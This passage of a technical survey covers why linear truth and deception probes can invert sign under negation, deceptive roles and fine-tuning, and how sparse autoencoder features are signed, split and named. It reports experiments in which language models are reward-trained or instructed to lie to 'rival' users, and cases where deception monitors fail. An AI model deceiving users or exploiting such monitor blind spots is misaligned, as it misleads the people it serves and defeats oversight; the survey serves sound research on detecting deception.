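Adding negated sentences helps a method that uses labels but can mislead one that doesn't. In the example, the true-minus-false differences are (4, 6) for the affirmative pair and (4, −6) for the negated pair. A method that uses labels can average them to get (4, 0), which is the general direction. A method that looks for the axis of largest differences squares them first, so the 6 and the −6 no longer cancel. The totals are 16 + 16 = 32 along the general direction and 36 + 36 = 72 along the polarity-dependent one, so the method chooses the polarity-dependent axis, and no single sign makes that axis right for both kinds of sentence. Vicidomini found this on a mixture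 of affirmative and negated pairs, where his label-free axis had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

### The sign changes with depth and with training

The relative size of the two directions varies from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes classified these sentences almost perfectly. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while probes from the middle layers did well. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated.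 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a fixed property.

Further training can also change the sign. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes on simple geographic statements and applied them to negated ones. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes separated the negated statements with the wrong sign, with AUROCs equivalent to about 0.18 and 0.16. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the equivalent figures were 0.69 and 0.98. Probes fitted on the negated statements themselves separated them perfectly both before and after fine-tuning.

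The Apertus base model's own answers also ranked the negated statements in reverse. Someone who chose the probe's sign to match the model's answers on these statements would have been unlikely to notice the problem. Laubrock suggests that the answers followed the same "belongs together" direction, but didn't check this for each statement.

Some models may not have the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, and compares Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as showing strong generalization across simple logical changes to a statement but weaker generalization to broad knowledge tests.

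### Measuring consistency across polarity without labels

A probe that inverts on negated statements labels a statement and its negation both true or both false. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) propose two measures of this inconsistency in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In some pairs, one statement is the other with "not" added. They make two versions of each statement, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No", and score all four texts with a CCS probe.

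Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $c$ and $d$ those for the harmful one. Polar Consistency is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2\right]\cdot \text{sign}(a-c)\cdot \text{sign}(d-b).$$

The probe should accept the safe statement as strongly as it rejects the harmful one, so the squared terms should be close to zero. The two signs make the result negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index is $ac + bd$, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Three examples from Sadiekh and colleagues follow.

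| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The top two rows have nearly the same values, although one is close to the reverse of the other. If every output $p$ becomes $1-p$, the squared terms don't change and both signs reverse, so Polar Consistency stays the same. The Contradiction Index also stays the same when the four outputs add up to two. These measures therefore can't detect a probe that is reversed for both polarities, but they can detect one that is reversed for only one. For instance, a probe with outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.88 and 0.12 has a Contradiction Index of 0.80.

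Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two measures by about 0.27 and 0.32 on average, whereas switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. This suggests that the measures depend on the meaning of "not" rather than on the presence of an extra word. But the median Contradiction Index was 0.41 even in layers that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has an index of 0.5, so a probe can separate the statements fairly well and still show little of the consistency that these measures are meant to detect.

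### The ally and the rival

A change in what the model is supposed to answer is more relevant to detecting deception than negation, which is easy to spot in a text, but it is also harder to spot. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied such a change in a small game. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the user's message assigns one letter to 0 and the other to 1. The letters change at random from trial to trial, so no letter always means "1".

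| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, because the model can be trusted to answer honestly on them, and uses the secret bits as labels. Another researcher fits a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. The labels and activations are identical, so both researchers get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Neither more ally trials nor a high score on held-out ally trials can settle which property the probe tracks.

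The two readings make opposite predictions about rivals. Write $a$ for the probe's AUROC on rival trials with the secret bit as the label. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so using it as the label swaps the positive and negative groups. This has the same effect on the AUROC as reversing the scores, which turns $a$ into $1-a$. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

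For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.3 and 0.8, and two with bit 0 score 0.6 and 0.9. Only one of the four comparisons favours bit 1 (0.8 against 0.6), so the probe has an AUROC of 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two values sum to 1 whatever the model does, because the labels are opposite, but finding $a$ takes an experiment.

### What the probes found

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2. After training, the model gave false answers on every rival trial in the evaluation. Probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs with different random seeds. Probes fitted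 on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 in all three runs. Both kinds of probe read the last-layer activations at the position just before the answer.

The table shows these runs alongside others. In the "instructed" rows, a system prompt told the model to deceive rivals, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
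| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three seeds | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with smaller steps and batches | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
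| Llama-3.1-8B, instructed | 45.7% | 0.983 | 1.000 |

The instructed rows show that a feature can switch sign under deceptive instructions while the model's weights stay the same.

Probes did not invert in the bottom three rows. The two reward-trained models there gave every rival the same value and had not learned to lie to them. That value was false about half the time because the secret bit was 0 or 1 about equally often. An average rate of false answers would hide this, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the bit.

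The rate of deception doesn't predict inversion in any simple way. The probe on Gemma-2-9B inverted at a deception rate of 79.7%. In a version of the game without letter codes, Mistral-7B lied on every rival trial and its probe still scored 0.970, although that model was also wrong with nearly half of its allies. Every probe fitted on allies inverted in the recorded models that were truthful to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on at least 90% of rival trials. In one run it then fell from 0.828 to 0.372 as the rate of lying rose from 95.9% to 96.4%. A probe may therefore work on a model that lies half the time but fail on one that nearly always lies.

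Mixed fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so the larger training set may have helped, though having half the data is unlikely to explain an almost perfect reversal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that the variety of training datasets mattered more than their size, which makes the difference less worrying. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and these may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving anyone.

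The task is also very simple, with a one-letter answer and the secret written in the prompt, so a perfect probe might only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. It could read a stated bit by layer 4, which suggests that in the queue version it was reading something the model had computed. In a repeat of that experiment, the ally-fitted probe fell as low as 0.374. But reinforcement learning failed in all three attempts to teach a model to deceive only rivals in this version, so the near-total inversion has been shown only for stated bits.

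### Why flipping the probe doesn't repair it

Flipping the probe raises its AUROC on rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994, but the flipped probe then ranks ally trials backwards. Changing the cut-off can't help either, because AUROC doesn't depend on one.

The difficulty is that truth is the exclusive-or of the speaker's role and the prescribed answer. Let $r$ be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, and let $m$ be the prescribed answer. The secret bit is 1 when exactly one of $r$ and $m$ is 1. Suppose a probe could read only these two features and computed $\alpha m + \beta r + k$, with a positive result meaning that the bit is 1. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

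$$\alpha + k > 0, \qquad \beta + k > 0, \qquad k < 0, \qquad \alpha + \beta + k < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $\alpha + \beta + 2k > 0$, and adding the last two gives $\alpha + \beta + 2k < 0$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works, flipped or not. The star and planet sentences have the same structure, except that negation replaces the rival and "belongs together" replaces the prescribed answer.

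One could flip the probe's sign only for rivals. This is possible in the game because the user's role is given, but in ordinary use it would require knowing in advance when the model has a reason to deceive, which is much of what a deception probe is supposed to detect.

Mixed fitting succeeds because the activations contain something beyond role and prescribed answer that tracks the bit itself. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the ally-fitted and mixed directions at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would have been −1 if the mixed direction were just the ally-fitted direction with its sign flipped. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' results on held-out ally trials, so the probes are probably accurate in both roles, but this has not been established.

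Reading a different layer sometimes avoids the problem. In all the inverting models that Jayabahu plotted, the ally-fitted probe also reached 1.000 at some earlier layer. In the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, it did so only at layers 10 to 13. With negation, Poulis and colleagues found the inversion at layers 4 to 10 of a closely related model. A layer late enough to avoid the inversion with negation may therefore be too late to avoid it with rivals, and finding a layer that works for both requires labelled examples of both.

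### Frozen and refitted probes

A sign can also seem to change because the researcher has changed the probe. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the system prompt that tells Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict order. He trained one probe on a single version and applied it, frozen, to the other 14. For each of those 14, he compared the frozen probe with one refitted on that version's ally trials.

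On the strictest prompt, the change of sign on rival trials came from refitting the probe. The refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, and both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. Across prompts, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

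Prompts with similar rates of lying could have very different refitted probe scores. Two prompts produced lying rates of 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Among pairs of prompts whose lying rates were within five percentage points of each other, the median difference was 0.335 between refitted scores and 0.025 between frozen scores.

The activations do change with the prompt. Jayabahu compared activations on identical trials under different prompts. In the early layers, the wording affected activations on ally and rival trials about equally. From layer 16 onward, it affected those on rival trials more, for all 14 prompts. Refitting the probe mixes this change with the change in the probe's own direction, which freezing the probe avoids.

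Freezing a probe is also risky, because its direction may not suit the new context. Mixed probes frozen on the stated-bit game fell as low as 0.282 when the bit had to be worked out, although probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. It is best to report results for both frozen and refitted probes. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is present but along a different direction. If both succeed on ally trials but disagree on rival trials, the ally trials don't determine what either probe measures. Laubrock refitted the probe at each stage of training, so the change of sign he found could reflect a change in the activations, the probe, or both.

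### Below-chance results in other studies

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. To train the probe, they told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn from how the statement ended.

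In one example, the model had to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues hypothesize that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, this is the ally and rival problem in a realistic setting.

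Replacing the training prompts with a pair about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Flipping the original probe's sign would have given only 0.626 on the same dataset, and would have lowered its AUROC on another dataset from 0.984 to 0.016. The activations apparently contained much more information than any of these probes captured, because probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine out of ten. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance.

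Jayabahu gives a simple way to check a pair of training prompts. Let $d_h$ be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and $d_d$ the rate when told to deceive. If both prompts are equally common, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B in the rival game the rates were 0.118 and 0.688, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. At 100%, a probe could be tracking either one. Inserting the same statement under both prompts, as Natarajan and colleagues did, makes "told to deceive" agree with "the statement is false" exactly half the time. Such a probe has learned to detect an instruction and has no information about whether a statement is false.

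In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), deception probes had a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models on tasks unlike their training tasks. The models had since undergone reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with no reward for evading the probes. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the results varied too widely for the mean to indicate a consistent reversal. Probes for the tasks used in training remained effective. Taufeeque and colleagues have evidence that the representations drifted during training. Jayabahu doesn't dispute this or argue that perfect aliasing caused either of these low results.

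### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Some readings below 0.5 are noise. If a score has no relation to the label, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 75 of each, this is about 0.05, so 0.46 means little and 0.006 can't be an accident. Differences between training runs come on top of this. On one instructed model, Jayabahu's probes scored 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 with three different seeds.

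A reading well below 0.5 shows that the score is related to the property on those examples, but in the reverse of the expected order. This is evidence that the activations contain relevant information, because readings would be near 0.5 if the model had erased the truth from them. A low reading doesn't show that the model is hiding what it knows, that the probe ever measured truth, or that a flipped probe would work elsewhere.

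A probe can have a high average score on a test set even if its sign is inverted on part of it. Suppose that 90% of the statements are affirmative and 10% are negated, and that a probe gives +1 to true affirmative and false negated statements and −1 to the rest. A random true statement then scores higher than a random false one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18, so the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe is wrong about every negated statement. With equal numbers of both kinds, the AUROC would be 0.5, and the probe would seem uninformative.

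### A grid of contexts

The remedy is to fix the sign once and then score each kind of context separately. Besides negation and deception, at least three changes are worth testing: conversation length, a preceding premise, and task difficulty. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that probes carried over well between short conversations that ended in a lie but poorly to longer ones. Poulis and colleagues, discussing *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), note that a premise placed before a statement can shift a probe's output. In their own experiments, a probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when there were five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82.

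| What varies | Cells to include | What a correct ranking rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | True and false statements, with and without "not" | The axis tracks whether the things named belong together |
| Expected answer | The same question where the model should tell the truth and where it should lie | The axis tracks the prescribed answer |
| Model errors | Trials on which the model doesn't give the prescribed answer | The axis tracks the model's own output |
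| Answer symbol | Letters or words reassigned at random on each trial | The axis tracks a particular output token |
| Role | Honest and dishonest answers from characters whose role calls for a lie | The axis tracks departure from the role |
| Prompt wording | Several versions of the instructions, with frozen and refitted probes | The sign depends on one phrasing |
| Length | Short and long conversations, with the lie early and late | The axis works only near the end of a short text |
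| Premises | A statement alone and after a premise that leaves its truth unchanged | Surrounding text decides the verdict |
| Difficulty | Single facts, counting, arithmetic with several steps | The axis covers only recalled facts |
| Training stage | The model before and after each round of further training | The sign belongs to an older version of the model |

Each cell needs only about 25 true and 25 false examples. At that size, the standard deviation at chance is about 0.08, which is small enough to tell a score of 0.08 from one of 0.95. The expected-answer and polarity rows are worth crossing, since a probe could pass both tests separately and still fail on a negated statement made to a rival. Crossing them gives four cells and 200 examples in all. Testing more layers requires no further examples.

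If every cell is far below 0.5, the sign is wrong and flipping the probe corrects it. If the cells are high for one value of a factor and low for the other, the axis tracks some combination of truth and that factor. The researcher then has to fit a new probe on labelled examples with both values and test it on held-out examples of each. Cells near 0.5 indicate that the probe doesn't detect the property there, and a new probe fitted within those cells can show whether the activations contain it.

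## Sign and identity in sparse autoencoder features

A probe and its reverse can fit the same data equally well. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a feature of a standard SAE, because its activation can't be negative, so the texts on which it is active determine which way it points. However, the same constraint prevents the feature from representing the opposite end of its axis.

### One axis, two features

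Take activations with only two numbers, and let (0.6, 0.8) be the direction from honest to dishonest. A single signed feature could cover this axis, with a strength of 3 for a flat lie and −2 for a frank admission. A standard SAE needs two features, one with the column (0.6, 0.8) and one with the column (−0.6, −0.8). For an activation at position $s$ on the axis, their strengths are

$$f_{\text{dishonest}} = \max(0, s), \qquad f_{\text{honest}} = \max(0, -s),$$

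and $s$ is the first minus the second. Many SAEs also set weak strengths to zero. The table uses a cut-off of 0.5.

| Text | Activation | Position $s$ | "Dishonest" feature | "Honest" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lie | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Half-truth | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frank admission | (−1.2, −1.6) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The "dishonest" feature is 0 for three of these texts, but only one of them is a frank admission, so a 0 is not evidence of honesty. That evidence would have to come from an "honest" feature, which the dictionary may not contain. Without one, the SAE reconstructs the admission as (0, 0), the same as the recipe. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes how a dictionary can either split an axis such as male–female or positive–negative sentiment between two features or represent only one side of it.

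In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be inactive merely because others scored slightly higher, since the SAE keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded. On GPT-2, when the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and $k$ increased with it, this rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. For features active at least half the time, it fell only from 99.8% to 95.6%.

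When Huang and colleagues varied the two settings separately, dictionary size hardly mattered. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it made the reconstructions more accurate. Letting more features through makes the rare ones less dependable because the cut-off then falls where many scores are nearly equal, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Some of these features may track wording, and those should change when the wording does. But a feature for dishonesty is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so a single reading of zero from it is weak evidence that dishonesty is absent.

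### Allowing negative strengths

Sparsity alone doesn't require strengths to be positive. Let $u$ be a feature's score before the encoder sets anything to zero, and suppose that a strength $z$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-u)^2$, plus a fixed $\lambda$ if $z$ is not zero. Keeping the score ($z = u$) costs $\lambda$, and dropping it ($z = 0$) costs $u^2/2$. Keeping it is cheaper whenever

$$|u| > \sqrt{2\lambda}.$$

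With $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is 1, so this rule keeps both 1.5 and −1.5. Zhu and colleagues show that adding the requirement $z \geq 0$ to the same objective gives the common JumpReLU encoder, which discards the −1.5. The usual ReLU and TopK encoders also require $z \geq 0$.

AbsTopK is an alternative to TopK that keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. With $k = 2$ and scores of 2.5, −3.1, 1.2 and −0.2, TopK keeps 2.5 and 1.2, while AbsTopK keeps −3.1 and 2.5. One AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

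Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models and found that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. In one test, they trained a classifier on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it confused gender with profession. They then removed a few SAE features and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK recovered 35% of it, JumpReLU 28% and TopK 26%, and AbsTopK recovered the most in all eight combinations of model and layer. It did worse than the other methods on some other measures, such as detecting a concept from a few features at one layer of the same model.

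These gains may depend on the SAEs' training recipe. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained every variant with the same recipe on Pythia-160M, a small language model. AbsTopK had a higher reconstruction error than TopK (0.177 against 0.166) and a worse score on the test of confused concepts (0.330 against 0.381).

### Halving the dictionary

If one signed feature can replace an opposed pair, a dictionary can be smaller. Suppose that a standard dictionary needs $N$ features and that a share $p$ of them belong to such pairs. A signed dictionary needs

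$$(1-p)N + \frac{pN}{2} = N\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right).$$

It can be half the size if every feature has an opposite, but only 5% smaller if a tenth of them belong to pairs.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested a version with half as many features. Each feature has a gate with two thresholds. A score above the upper threshold makes the feature positive, a score below the lower one makes it negative, and anything in between gives zero. A separate calculation sets the feature's strength, so the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink it. They compared 16,384 of these signed features with 32,768 ordinary gated ones at three sites in each of two models.

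The smaller, signed dictionary explained about as much of the variance as the larger one, to within 0.025 at all six sites. At three of them, it did at least as well at every comparable sparsity level. With about 64 features active per token, its share of dead features, which are never active and so waste capacity, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Part of that advantage comes from its smaller size. Compared with an ordinary dictionary of equal size, the signed one had fewer dead features at five sites and more at the sixth.

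At that sixth site, the full-sized signed dictionary broke down during training. In the worst run, its reconstructions were much further from the true activations than if it had always predicted the average activation. Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure to the step at which the thresholds start to change, and found that periodically resetting the thresholds of dead features prevents it.

### A name for each end

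Signed features bring back the ambiguity that requiring non-negative strengths had removed. Multiplying a feature's column, encoder weights and encoder constant by −1 flips the sign of its strength, but doesn't change strength times column or the absolute value that AbsTopK uses for selection. Training therefore can't determine the feature's sign. Nelson and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an identifiable SAE, which counts two dictionaries as the same if they differ only in the order and signs of their features.

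Wieciech and colleagues tested whether a feature's two sides are opposites, so that naming one would also describe the other, on 150 of their features that were active with both signs. Two language models judged how the sides of each feature were related, using unlabelled sets of texts from each side. Both judges gave the same answer for 135 features, and only two of those (1.5%) had sides that were coherent opposites. One of the rare opposites had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. For 64% of features, the sides were unrelated, about the same as for sides taken at random from different features (65%). The judges' agreement was only moderate, but they recognised all four of the clear opposites planted as a check.

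Geometry explains how unrelated properties come to share a feature. Take two properties that never occur together, and let $c$ be the cosine between their directions, zero or negative. The best shared column loses a fraction

$$\frac{1+c}{2}$$

of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing, directions with a cosine of −0.6 lose 20%, and directions at right angles lose half. The loss depends only on the angle between the directions and not on what they mean. When space in the dictionary is short, training can accept some loss to fit two properties into one column.

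So if one end of a signed feature means "deception", its other end may mean something like "recipes". Each end needs a name based on its own texts. Ordinary dictionaries are no safer in this respect: among pairs of features with nearly opposite columns in the gated SAEs, 63% were unrelated. Someone looking for an "honest" feature to go with a "dishonest" one can't find it just by looking for the opposite column. (The two ends of a signed feature do tend to have opposite effects on the model's next-word probabilities, but that is a fact about the model's behaviour rather than about the names.)

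### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature with a clear direction may not match the concept in its name. One reason is splitting, where a small dictionary might have a single feature for deception and a larger one has separate features for lying to customers, bluffing at cards and forging documents. All three are valid, but someone who replaces the old feature with the bluffing one will miss the lies to customers. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. Wieciech and colleagues summarise that work as showing that some features in larger dictionaries are new, while others break down into combinations of simpler ones.

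Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one. The activation for "short" contains $u + v$, so reconstructing it takes both features. If training changes the column for "short" to $u + v$, that feature can reconstruct it alone. The sparsity penalty, counted as strength times column length, falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ with no loss of accuracy. The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", though it still activates on "sun" and "sand".

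Someone who names the feature from its strongest examples will see only words that start with S and has no reason to suspect that the feature misses others. A feature for deception could similarly miss phishing emails if the dictionary also has a phishing feature. Finding such gaps requires labels. Zhu and colleagues train a supervised probe to recognise first letters, then look for words that the probe gets right but that don't activate the main SAE feature. If another active feature points partly along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the missing information.

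### Training the same dictionary twice

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts don't learn the same features. Nelson and colleagues matched the columns of such SAEs on Pythia-160M as closely as possible. With TopK, matched columns had an average cosine of 0.81. Each SAE used 40 active features per token, and the overlap score of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 matched features active in the other SAE. AbsTopK raised this to about 31 of 40, its clearest advantage on real activations in that study.

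Similar columns don't guarantee similar readings. Take a dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an activation of (2, 1). Two different pairs of features rebuild it exactly:

$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1).$$

One encoder could use the first pair and another the second, so the third feature would be inactive in one SAE and active in the other, on the same text and with the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of difference.

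They also prove that two trained SAEs must nearly agree, up to order and signs, if both reconstruct activations accurately, if their columns stay close to right angles with one another, whether active on the same or different examples, and if features occur in varied enough combinations. To get closer to these conditions, they start from AbsTopK, penalise overlapping columns, and let the encoder refine its answer over five steps instead of one. On artificial data with random true features, the results were almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia-160M, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error of all, but its overlap between runs was 0.375, slightly below that of plain TopK. No method in this work met the conditions for a unique answer on a real language model.

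Training on more data makes SAE features more reproducible, though not as quickly as the usual measures suggest. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

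| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Without the 0.7 requirement, 67% of the BatchTopK features had an agreed partner at only 5 million, but such a partner can have an entirely different meaning. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's feature responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

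Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print also have the same feature number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, different starting weights would probably give even fewer matches. But according to Ghosh and colleagues, an earlier study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary between runs carry little information and fall within groups of directions that do recur. The model's information may therefore be stable even though its division into single features is not. That is reassuring for reconstruction, but it doesn't help anyone who has named one of the features that vary.

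### Partly random dictionaries

If trained features correspond to real properties of a model, an SAE with randomly chosen parts should do much worse than a fully trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) introduces three such baselines. The first fixes every decoder column at its random starting value, the second fixes the encoder weights, and the third trains each decoder column but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

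The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretation (in which a language model names features and tests the names), 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

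Most of the closest results come from the third baseline, which is only partly random. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of its squared length in directions it has learned, and the encoder is fully trained. With the columns fixed, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE. Training evidently contributes something, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs in general.

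Their artificial data give a more direct test, because the true features are known. They mixed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss a rare feature that someone wants to monitor.

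### Moving a name to another dictionary

A feature's name applies only to that feature in one trained dictionary. "Feature 2782 means deception" is incomplete without the model and its version, the layer, the particular SAE and, for a signed feature, whether the name describes the positive or negative end. Retraining with a new seed, a larger dictionary or more data produces a different feature 2782, whose meaning has to be established separately.

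When only the dictionary changes, a feature's old column can suggest candidate matches in the new dictionary. Requiring both the encoder and decoder directions to match closely will rule out many false matches, but the final test is to run the same anchor texts through the old and new features and compare which ones activate each. The anchors should cover several kinds of the named property, with a few paraphrases of each, because splitting or absorption may have moved some kinds to other features. If one old feature has become several, the name may have to cover the group.

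A change in the model is easier to overlook. If someone fine-tunes the model but keeps the old SAE, every column stays the same, so comparing directions can't show whether the feature still works. Checking that requires running the anchors through the new model.

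## Naming features with a language model

In auto-interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate an SAE feature and writes a short description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions. The method is good enough for searching a dictionary of features, but a description can get a high score and still be too broad, too narrow, or the opposite of the right one.

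### How auto-interpretation works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain individual neurons. A second model estimated how active a neuron would be on every token of a text, and the score measured how closely these estimates matched the real values. Estimating every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no questions, which take less, when they extended the method to millions of SAE features.

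*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-step version of this to all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B.

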